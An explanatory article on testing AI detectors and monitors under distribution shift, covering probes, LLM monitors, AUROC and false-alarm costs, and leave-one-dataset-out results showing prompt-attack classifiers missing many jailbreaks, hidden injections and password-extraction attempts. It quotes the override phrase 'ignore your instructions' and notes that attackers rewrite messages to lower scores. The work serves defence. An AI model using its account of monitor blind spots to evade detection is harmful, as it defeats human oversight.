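# Testing AI detectors and monitors under distribution shift: what out-of-distribution tests should vary

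## What it means to test a detector out of distribution

A detector is a system that scores a piece of data for some property. The data may be a message to a chatbot, an essay, a photograph or the log of a software agent's work. The property may be that a message is a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a language model do something its developer trained it to refuse), that a statement is a lie, or that a machine wrote an essay. A monitor is a detector that runs on an AI system's inputs, outputs or activity while people use the system. Developers of language models run monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every attack.

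Developers usually test a detector on examples held out from the data they built it on, and the results are often close to perfect. The data in use are different. Messages may be longer, come from people with other habits, or describe a kind of harm missing from the training set, and the detector may then miss many true cases or flag a lot of harmless material. An out-of-distribution test checks for this failure in advance by running the detector on examples that differ from its training data in a known way.

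### How a detector arrives at a score

Most monitors of language models are either activation probes or LLM monitors. (Detectors of AI-written text and of faked images are often classifiers that work on the text or the pixels directly, but they too end in a score.)

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token at every layer by a long list of numbers, the token's activation. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In the simplest design that Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the probe multiplies each token's activation x_j by a list of learned weights w, averages the results over the n tokens, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function σ:

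score = σ( (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j + b )

Developers fit w and b to labelled examples so that harmful texts score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The fitting does not separate harmfulness from other features that happened to occur with it in those examples.

Averaging across tokens is also a design choice. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways of combining tokens, including the mean, the maximum, the last token alone and averages with learned weights. The choice can matter more on very long texts, where a plain mean can dilute the signal from one harmful paragraph among thousands of harmless tokens, while a maximum gives every extra token another chance to trigger the detector.

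An LLM monitor is a language model prompted to read a text or transcript and judge it. The operator can take a yes or no from its reply, or ask for a rating. McKenzie and colleagues get a finer score without asking the model for a verdict. They give it the text with two continuations, one calling the text high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes, and measure the probability the model assigns to each. The score is the probability of the "high-stakes" continuation divided by the sum of the two probabilities.

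The main practical difference between probes and LLM monitors is cost. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. An LLM monitor has to process the whole text again, and Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost of the service if the monitor is about as capable as the model it monitors.

An LLM monitor, like a probe, can suffer from a mismatch between the data it was built on and the data it is used on. Although the model was not fitted to labelled cases of the property, whoever wrote its prompt had certain cases in mind, kept the wording that worked on certain examples and set the alarm level on those examples.

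### What changes when a distribution shifts

Let x be the input and y its label, such as 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected half a dozen competing names for the mismatch between training and use and proposed one definition: dataset shift occurs when the joint distribution differs between training and testing. "Distribution shift" means the same thing here.

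The joint distribution splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of the input given the label. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a team trains a jailbreak detector on short English chat messages and then runs it on long German documents that users paste in. What counts as a jailbreak has not changed, but the detector was not trained on texts like these. The shift would not harm a detector that had learned the true rule for all possible inputs, but training data constrain the rule only where there are data, and many different rules fit the short English messages equally well.

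Prior probability shift is a change in how common each class is, P(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, a training set may be half jailbreaks because its makers wanted plenty of both classes, while in real traffic one message in ten thousand is a jailbreak. The messages in each class still look like those in training.

Concept shift is a change in what counts as a true case. P(y | x) changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. For example, a university might at first allow students to polish their essays with a chatbot, then later decide that polished essays count as AI-written. The correct label for those essays changes even though the essays don't, so a detector fitted to the old labels is now wrong about them, however well it performed before.

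These labels depend on which way causation runs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift only for problems in which the input determines the class, as when a cardholder's behaviour makes a transaction fraudulent. They define prior probability shift only for problems in which the class determines the input, as when a disease produces its symptoms. Detectors face both kinds of problem, since a request's content makes it harmful, while an essay's authorship produces its wording. When a new chatbot writes in a new style, P(x | y) changes for the AI-written class, which is concept shift on their definition even though the meaning of "AI-written" has not changed. Test designers will usually find a plain statement of what changed more useful than the formal name.

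### Why a random split measures none of this

The usual way to test a classifier is to pool the labelled examples, shuffle them, train on perhaps 80% and test on the rest. Apart from sampling noise, both parts then have the same joint distribution P(x, y), which means the same distribution of inputs, the same share of true cases and the same labelling rule. This test catches a detector that has memorised individual examples, but it cannot catch one that relies on something all the examples from one source share.

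Suppose that every jailbreak in the pool comes from one public collection, full of elaborate role-play, and every harmless text comes from an archive of office email. A detector can then do very well by recognising office email, which is a shortcut: a feature that predicts the label in this pool but has no lasting link to the property the detector is meant to find. The shortcut also works on the test part of the pool, which contains the same kinds of role-play and email. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) makes this argument about classifiers of malicious prompts. Its remedy, leaving whole datasets out of training, is covered in the section "Prompt-attack classifiers tested on datasets held out of training".

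Cross-validation repeats the random split several times, so it has the same problem. More data from the same pool doesn't help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the detector performs on that pool. The pool often has what Moreno-Torres and colleagues call sample selection bias, meaning that some examples were more likely to be included than others, as when a survey reaches the researcher's own students but no prisoners. A random split leaves the same bias in both halves.

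The worry that a detector's test data may be too similar to its training data predates language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) discussed an evaluation of systems that detect break-ins to computer networks. The evaluation had found encouragingly low false alarm rates, but he pointed out that the developers had training data very similar to the evaluation data, so one could object that the evaluation had not sufficiently tested how the systems handled false alarms.

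### The axes along which data differ

An out-of-distribution test has to change some specific property, called an axis of shift. Eight axes cover most of the shifts that detectors encounter.

| Axis | Data the developers used | Data the detector then receives |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Jailbreaks from one public collection | Jailbreaks that a different group collected |
| Topic | Questions about chemistry | Questions about computer security |
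| Format | Plain chat messages | The same requests inside an email or a tool's output |
| Length | Single paragraphs | Documents of several hundred pages |
| Kind of behaviour | Outright false statements | Statements that mislead by leaving something out |
| Model or generator version | Essays from one chatbot | Essays from its successor |
| Time | Messages from two years ago | This month's messages, with new slang and new events |
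| Attacker | People who do not know that a detector exists | People who rewrite a message until its score drops |

The axes do not map one to one onto the formal types. A change of topic is mostly covariate shift, while the passage of time can bring all three types at once: new inputs, a different share of attacks and a revised policy on what is forbidden.

Shifts also tend to occur together. Texts from a new source usually differ from the old ones in format and length as well, so a poor result on that source shows that the detector fails there but not why. To find the cause, a tester has to change one property and hold the rest fixed, for instance by changing only the format of the same requests. Changing several properties at once is closer to what happens in use, so both designs are useful. The section "How to choose which shifts to test" discusses how to choose between them.

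Axes of variation also differ in which class they change. A new kind of lie changes the true cases, so the detector may miss them, while a new topic in ordinary traffic changes the harmless cases and may cause false alarms. A test made up only of novel attacks doesn't measure those false alarms. Good tests of false alarms include hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble true cases, such as a security engineer's question about how to patch the same flaw that an attacker would exploit.

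Unlike shifts along the other axes, a shift caused by an attacker depends on the detector. For example, a person who learns that a probe handles long documents badly will send long documents. Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe that an adversary may alter the test distribution arbitrarily within the constraints of the attack, and so can introduce any kind of shift. Testing on a fixed set of old attacks therefore shows, at best, part of how a detector would perform against someone trying to beat it.

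### Thresholds, errors and AUROC

A detector gives each example a score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful examples that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

Researchers often want a number that does not depend on the threshold, and the common choice is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of true cases caught against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simpler meaning, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

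AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a random true case and S⁻ the score of a random negative one. It is the probability that the true case scores higher, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

A shift in the data can raise a detector's false positive rate at a fixed threshold without changing its AUROC. In a toy example, three harmful messages score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order (only 0.4 against 0.5 is wrong), so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector catches two of the three harmful messages and raises no false alarms. Now suppose that a change of format adds 0.15 to every score. The order of the messages doesn't change, so AUROC is still 0.89. But the harmless message that scored 0.5 now scores 0.65, so the false positive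 rate at the old threshold rises from zero to one in three.

The damage is easier to overlook with more realistic numbers. Suppose the scores, before the sigmoid, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 4.37 for harmful ones. AUROC is then 0.999, and a threshold of 3.09 catches 90% of harmful cases at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A shift that raises every score by 0.76 leaves AUROC unchanged but, at the same threshold, raises the false positive rate tenfold, to 1%. The detection rate also rises, to about 98%, so a tester who looked only at that and AUROC would conclude that the detector had improved.

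The same distinction appears in research on how vehicles recognise objects with laser scanners. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) lists several reasons a threshold may no longer meet its limit under new conditions. The scores of right and wrong detections may overlap more, wrong detections may become more common, or all the scores may shift up or down. Only the change in overlap affects AUROC. The shift in scores is the mildest of these problems because a new threshold fixes it, whereas no threshold can restore lost separation.

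Another weakness of AUROC is that it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Gao objects that operators deploy a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold, never an AUROC. If the harmful bell curve moves from 4.37 to 3, AUROC falls only to 0.98, but at the threshold that allows 0.1% false positives, the detector would catch fewer than half of the harmful cases. AUROC is still useful because a drop under shift means the detector has lost some of its ability to tell the classes apart, which resetting the threshold will not restore. But an unchanged AUROC is not evidence that the alarm still works as its operator intended.

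### What a small change in the false positive rate costs

When harmful interactions are rare, a rise in a monitor's false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% can greatly increase the reviewers' work. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 interactions, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90 of those. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 999,900 harmless interactions produce about 1,000 false alarms, so reviewers receive about 1,090 flags, of which about 8% are correct. If a shift raises the rate to 1%, there are about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, the reviewing time grows from about 90 hours to about 840.

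| False positive rate | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Correct flags, real traffic | Correct flags, half-harmful test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 of 100 | about 1,000 | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 98.9% |

The last column gives the result for the same detector on a test set in which half of the examples are harmful. There the shift lowers the result by only one percentage point, which would worry few people. The gap between the last two columns is due to prior probability shift, a change in how common the classes are. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) points out that such changes do not affect AUROC. They do, however, determine whether anyone can use the alarm.

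Axelsson made this argument with Bayes' theorem for network intrusions. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, about twenty of which come from attacks. Even a detector that catches every attack record needs a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and he expected that staff would have stopped paying attention. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system far more than the detection rate does. This is true for the share of alarms that are real, but misses still matter, since a shift that cuts the number caught from 90 to 50 lets another 40 harmful interactions through.

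The number of false alarms also depends on whether the rate is per step or per task. A monitor of a software agent may score every step, while the reviewer or user has to deal with alarms task by task. Gao shows how quickly the two rates diverge. If each harmless step has probability p of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a task of n steps has probability 1 − (1 − p)^n of at least one. With p at 5% and ten steps, that is 40%. Longer tasks therefore bring more false alarms per task even if the detector is just as accurate on each step.

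Resetting the threshold for new conditions requires harmless examples from those conditions. Gao calculates that certifying with confidence 1 − δ that a threshold keeps the false positive rate below α requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) independent harmless cases. At 95% confidence, that is 59 cases for a 5% rate and 2,995 for the 0.1% rate in the example above. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the sample, so an operator who wants it for long documents as well as short messages needs a separate sample of nearly 3,000 for each.

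## Prompt-attack classifiers tested on datasets held out of training

Companies that run chatbots or software agents usually want to catch malicious prompts, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests (such as for bomb-making instructions), and prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker plants in material an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey them. Classifiers for such prompts often have an AUROC above 0.99 when their developers test them on a random split of pooled public datasets. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured how much of this performance remains when every test prompt comes from a dataset not used in training.

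### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's pool holds about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% are malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content (AdvBench and HarmBench), role-play jailbreaks (WildJailbreak), instructions hidden in emails, code, tables and tool outputs (BIPIA, LLMail and InjecAgent), and attempts to make a chatbot reveal a secret password (Mosscap). The harmless prompts include emails from the energy company Enron and everyday instructions from collections such as Dolly. One dataset had only 114 prompts and shared its set-up with Mosscap, so Fomin merged the two, leaving 17 datasets for the test.

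The main classifier is an activation probe that reads only the last token of the user's message. Fomin used logistic regression to train such probes on four language models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-27B, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-3.5.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO, has these steps:

1. Remove every prompt of one dataset from the pool.
2. Train a new probe on the other 16 datasets.
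3. Score the removed prompts with that probe.
4. Return the dataset to the pool, remove the next one, and repeat until each dataset has had its turn.
5. Compute the accuracy on each dataset, and one AUROC over the scores of all the prompts together.

The procedure comes from research on domain generalisation, which studies how well classifiers work on data from a new setting. It requires a separate training run for each dataset. Each run takes minutes with logistic regression, but the repeated runs could require too much compute when the detector is a large fine-tuned model.

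### How far performance falls

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a malicious one in about 1 of 250 pairs under cross-validation, and in about 1 of 11 pairs under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. Its AUROC was 0.997 on the official test splits of six of the datasets. These splits did not reveal the problem either, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

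For those six datasets, Fomin also compared accuracy on the official test split with accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training.

| Dataset | Accuracy, official test split | Accuracy, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (injections and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
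| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and deepset's test split has only 116 prompts, so its small gap could be noise. The large gaps are far too big to be noise. The Enron row matters most for anyone who reviews alarms. All of these emails are harmless, so the drop in accuracy means the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% just because the probe had not trained on emails from this archive.

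The results also differ between models in ways that cross-validation does not show. With InjecAgent held out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

An AUROC of 0.912 can accompany a low detection rate at strict thresholds. When Fomin set the threshold so that the Llama probes flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts under LODO, the probes caught 46% of harmful requests, about 20% of jailbreaks and of injections hidden in documents, and under 12% of password-extraction attempts. At a 3% false positive rate, they caught between 54% and 64% of each group. LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, caught 97% of harmful requests at the same false positive rate but fewer than 30% of the jailbreaks and hidden injections. A probe with a large gap can therefore still be the better detector for some attacks, since the gap measures how far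 off its developers' estimate was and not how the probe ranks against the alternatives.

LLM monitors were no more consistent. Fomin had Llama-3.1-8B judge the same kinds of text using four versions of the prompt. Detection of hidden injections ranged from 11%, with a false positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false positive rate of 18.9%. The prompt with the 93% detection rate cast the model as a security analyst, and with it the model also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.

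### How the dataset gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In these eleven, any feature that identifies the dataset also identifies the label. Enron is one of the five harmless datasets, so a probe could classify its prompts correctly just by recognising office email.

Fomin tested how easy the datasets are to tell apart by training a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the final-layer activations, and 96.6% using the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for any given token and the rest are zero. Researchers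 use these features because many have a recognisable meaning, such as role-play or talk of explosives.

That the information is available does not show that the malicious-prompt classifier uses it. Fomin's measure of use is called retention. Train a classifier on all the datasets and let w_j be the weight it gives to feature j. Then train it again without dataset i, and call the new weight w_j^(−i). The retention of the feature is the smallest ratio between the two over all the datasets:

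r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose there are three datasets, one feature that responds to the word "password", and another that responds to phrases such as "ignore your instructions".

| | "password" | "ignore your instructions" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with all datasets | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Weight without Mosscap | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Weight without AdvBench | 1.9 | 1.35 |
| Weight without Enron | 2.1 | 1.5 |
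| Smallest ratio (retention) | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The "password" feature keeps only a tenth of its weight when Mosscap is missing, so its value to the classifier depends almost entirely on that one dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention, the share of its weight it keeps, is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 (28%) of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama are shortcuts, as are 22 (44%) of the 50 on Gemma. The cut-off is a matter of choice, and on Llama the share of shortcuts would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

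Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts fire about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, so a simple check of firing rates would catch them. The other six fire more often on malicious prompts, so they would pass that check, but one of them keeps only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset is left out.

Retention can be low even for a feature that legitimately indicates an attack. In the invented example, a request for a password is a real sign of a password-extraction attack. If only one dataset contains such attacks, the feature gets low retention for the same reason a formatting quirk would. A low value shows that the evidence for a feature comes from one dataset, but someone still has to examine the feature to decide whether it is spurious.

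These shortcut features also do not explain the gap. When Fomin removed all 14, the average AUROC under LODO on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Removing them should have raised the AUROC if they had caused the gap. Fomin explains that many other features carry the same information and take their place, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Editing the prompts to find the shortcut

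In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortcut by changing the prompts. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one malicious dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new examples from the same datasets, accuracy was at least 98.8% for all seven language models tested. On other datasets, the probes caught only 0% to 31% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench, while correctly passing 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

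These results are much worse than Fomin's on the same test data. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best of these probes detected 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench, compared with 91% and 43% for a probe trained on 16 other datasets. The set-ups also differ in other ways, but the wider range of training sources probably explains much of the difference, at least for AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original malicious prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless questions. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of hard negatives such as a question about how to kill a Python process. This is good evidence that the probes responded to phrasing and alarming words. Their training data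 did little to discourage this, since Alpaca contains few harmless questions in the style of AdvBench.

Two further results are less convincing than they look. When GPT-4o also rephrased the innocent questions, the probes went back to passing 83% to 100% of them, which Wang and colleagues take as proof that sentence patterns had triggered the alarms. But the probes' low detection rates on unseen datasets suggest that they may pass most text unlike their malicious training examples, in which case any thorough rewording would have the same effect. A simple word-counting classifier also nearly matched the probes on test data from the training sources. This shows that word counts are enough to separate the datasets, but doesn't establish whether the probes rely on the same words.

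### Remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven methods to stop a classifier from relying on which dataset a prompt came from, and recorded the change in overall accuracy under LODO.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from large datasets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
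| The same, in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

These are all much smaller than the gap. The tuning was not exhaustive, and the gain from the adversarial method at the top of the table was unstable between runs, so a better version may exist.

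Deleting the 16 directions that identify datasets is the most informative attempt because it did harm. It raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34, whereas deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference (−0.02 points). Fomin concludes that the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing one kind of information damages the other. However, some overlap is unavoidable in this pool because most of the datasets are wholly malicious or wholly harmless, so even a perfect measure of maliciousness would help to identify the dataset. The experiment therefore shows that the two kinds of information can't be separated with these data, but not whether they could be with better data.

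### Leaving out a whole category of attack

When AdvBench is left out, training still includes HarmBench, another collection of direct harmful requests, so the test changes the source of the data but not the kind of attack. Fomin also ran a leave-one-category-out test, which removes all datasets in a category and so changes the topic too.

| Category left out | Accuracy, one dataset out | Accuracy, whole category out |
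|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Training on other datasets from the same category helped the probe a lot on held-out harmful requests, but barely at all on held-out jailbreaks and hidden injections. Accuracy on LLMail even rose by 10 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also removed from training. Datasets in the same category can evidently differ as much as datasets in different categories. Among the harmful requests, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench.

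Overall accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than under LODO, but a result from three attack categories is weak evidence that a change of topic matters less than a change of source. The two tests also overlap, because Mosscap is the only dedicated collection of password-extraction attempts in the pool, and leaving it out is close to leaving out a category.

A test that holds categories of attack out of training can still be too easy if the harmless prompts in training and testing come from the same source. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports such a test for a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Each round held out one of four families of attack, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false positives. But the harmless prompts came from one pool, split randomly between training and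 testing, so a detector could also have passed by learning to recognise that pool and flag everything else. Testing on harmless prompts from a source not used in training, along with the unseen attacks, would rule this out.

### Whether single-class datasets are to blame

Single-class datasets make shortcuts easy, so the gap might be an artefact of building a benchmark from them. Fomin therefore compared results on datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. On five of these, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than under cross-validation, with gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points. A large gap can therefore occur without single-class test data, although the average gap was 41.1 points with BIPIA, which is 95% malicious and so nearly single-class.

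This check does not fully rule out the single-class datasets as a source of shortcuts. Fomin does not specify whether they remained in the training data, and if they did, the probes could still have learned shortcuts from them. A mixed dataset may also have taken its attacks from one place and its harmless prompts from another, in which case each half behaves like a single-class dataset.

Part of the gap may simply reflect offsets between probes, since LODO scores each dataset with a different probe and some probes give higher scores overall than others. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. The pooled AUROC compares malicious prompts scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another, so these offsets lower it even if every probe ranks its own dataset well. Computing AUROC within a single dataset that contains both classes avoids this problem.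 Under LODO, that AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. On BIPIA, the probe had therefore lost most of its ability to tell the classes apart, and a new threshold would not restore it.

The definition of a malicious prompt also varies between datasets. Some of deepset's attacks, for example, try to draw out political bias, and training a classifier on bomb-making requests and stolen passwords wouldn't necessarily teach it to flag these. A commercial injection detector from ProtectAI caught none of the harmful requests in Fomin's pool, which is not a failure if its developers meant it to find only injections. Some apparent failures to generalise in LODO tests therefore reflect different definitions, so an operator should write down which prompts count as malicious before testing.

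### Whether a held-out public dataset resembles real traffic

LODO measures how well a detector handles one more public dataset, but an operator wants to know how well it will handle customers' prompts. Fomin acknowledges that the estimate could err in either direction. It is too optimistic if the datasets share collection methods, and it may be too pessimistic if they are less typical than real traffic. An audit found that 10.5% of the prompts in this pool, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. The probes had therefore already trained on some of the "unseen" harmless prompts, which is a definite sign that the estimate is optimistic.

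The clearest evidence that public collections can mislead comes from harmless data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on public datasets for four language models and set each threshold to flag 5% of a sample of Dolly prompts. The same thresholds flagged 12–20% of harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 15–26% in WildChat, two collections of prompts that real users typed into chatbots. Because the Dolly sample had only 200 prompts, the true rate there could be as high as about 9%, but not 20%. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positives back down, but the average share of attacks caught across twelve families of jailbreak fell from 77–95% to 40–71%, depending on the model.

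Dolly is also the dataset on which Fomin's probe did best under LODO, with a false positive rate of 0.4%. A detector can evidently let through carefully written instructions without any training on them and still flag many of the prompts that people actually type. Thresholds set on either ToxicChat or WildChat worked much better on the other than thresholds set on Dolly did, which suggests that someone else's real traffic is a better substitute for one's own than a curated dataset is. "Misuse probes for Gemini and the conditions of live traffic" covers tests built from a company's own traffic, which need no substitute.

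A pool like Fomin's also has few hard negatives, since most of its harmless prompts come from ordinary instructions and emails. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes them in a fixed test set, which combines unseen attacks with NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks.

When attacks are public, nobody can be sure that a dataset is new to the detector. LODO keeps a dataset out of the probe's training, but the underlying language model may already have been trained on it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten ready-made safety classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B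 fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some developers had trained on the public prompts. That may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of novelty. The new prompts are harder because they disguise harmful requests as business or research, and 93% of them are harmful, against about 62% of the public ones. A classifier that misses many harmful prompts therefore loses more accuracy on the new set, whether or not it was trained on the public one.

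Developers of commercial detectors have started to report leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) results. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) tests a security product on 16 public benchmarks and includes LODO among its checks. When one role-play benchmark was left out of training, accuracy on it was far below the average. The product's headline figures still come from random splits.

### Adding an instruction before the probe reads

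David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found a change that does improve results under LODO. They append a short instruction to the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the probe at the last token of that instruction. The system then discards the added computation, so the user's reply is the same as it would have been. The added text is only 29 tokens long and costs very little. (An earlier study introduced the technique to protect probes against typos, the subject of "Probes tested on typos and changes of writing style".)

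They tested it on 13 datasets, nine of which contain attacks, using the same Llama model as before, a larger Qwen-3.5 model and a newer, smaller Gemma. To avoid the problem with single-class datasets, they compared the attacks in each dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts, so that each dataset had its own AUROC. They also varied the added text to find out which part matters. The table gives the average change, in points, from a probe with no added text. "Detection" is the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

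| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B, detection | Gemma-4-12B, AUROC | Gemma-4-12B, detection | Qwen3.5-9B, AUROC | Qwen3.5-9B, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Read the message carefully" | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.6 | +17.3 | +0.8 | +4.7 |
| "Classify as A or B" | +3.6 | −8.4 | +2.7 | +17.6 | +1.2 | +4.2 |
| "Classify as malicious or benign" | +3.8 | +19.6 | +3.2 | +24.2 | +0.6 | +4.5 |

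Asking the model to sort the message into two classes improved the AUROC on Llama and Gemma even when the classes were the meaningless letters A and B. David and Fomin infer that the request to classify accounts for most of the improvement in ranking, and that naming the criterion adds little. At a strict threshold, however, the criterion matters a great deal, at least on Llama, where the A/B version caught fewer attacks than the plain probe despite its higher AUROC. An operator comparing the A/B and named-criterion prompts by AUROC alone would have judged them equivalent.

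Probes that combine many tokens also improved, in 110 of 120 pairings of probe and added text. The gains were largest on the datasets where the plain probe was weakest, and small on Qwen, whose plain probe already had an AUROC of about 0.94.

The added instruction raised average detection on Llama from about 31% to 51% at a 1% false positive rate, but the probe still missed about half of the attacks. David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the gap between cross-validation and LODO. Their 13 datasets are all chat-style and leave out BIPIA, LLMail, InjecAgent and the Enron emails, so there is no evidence yet that the instruction helps detect attacks hidden in documents or reduces false alarms on ordinary email.

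## Probes tested on typos and changes of writing style

In a paired test, the tester changes only how a message is written, for instance by adding typos, and scores the original and the edited version with the same detector. The request and its label stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the edit. A poor result on a held-out dataset is harder to explain, because the dataset may differ from the training data in several ways.

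### Scoring the same message twice

Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious messages before an edit and 890 after it. It may now miss ten messages that it caught before, or it may miss 60 that it caught before and catch 50 that it missed. In the second case, the verdict on 11% of the messages depends on how someone typed them, and only comparing verdicts message by message will reveal this. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found a similar gap with a much smaller disturbance, the rounding differences from running the same model with another batch size or numerical precision. The change in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, and the paper recommends judging probes by their agreement on individual examples.

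The tester should edit the harmless messages as well as the malicious ones, because typos can also cause false alarms. The training set should likewise include edited messages of both kinds. If only the attacks in it contain typos, the probe can learn to flag typos instead of malicious content.

### Checking that the label is still right

All of this assumes that the edit has left the label alone. Take an invented pair of prompts, the second a mistyped copy of the first:

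- How can I help my uncle diet?
- How can i hekp my uncle diet

One reviewer reads only the first version and another reads only the second. Each writes down what the sender wants and labels the message using the operator's written definition of harmful. The pair stays in the test if the two reviewers agree. Neither reviewer should see both versions, because someone who has read the clean one would know what the garbled one means.

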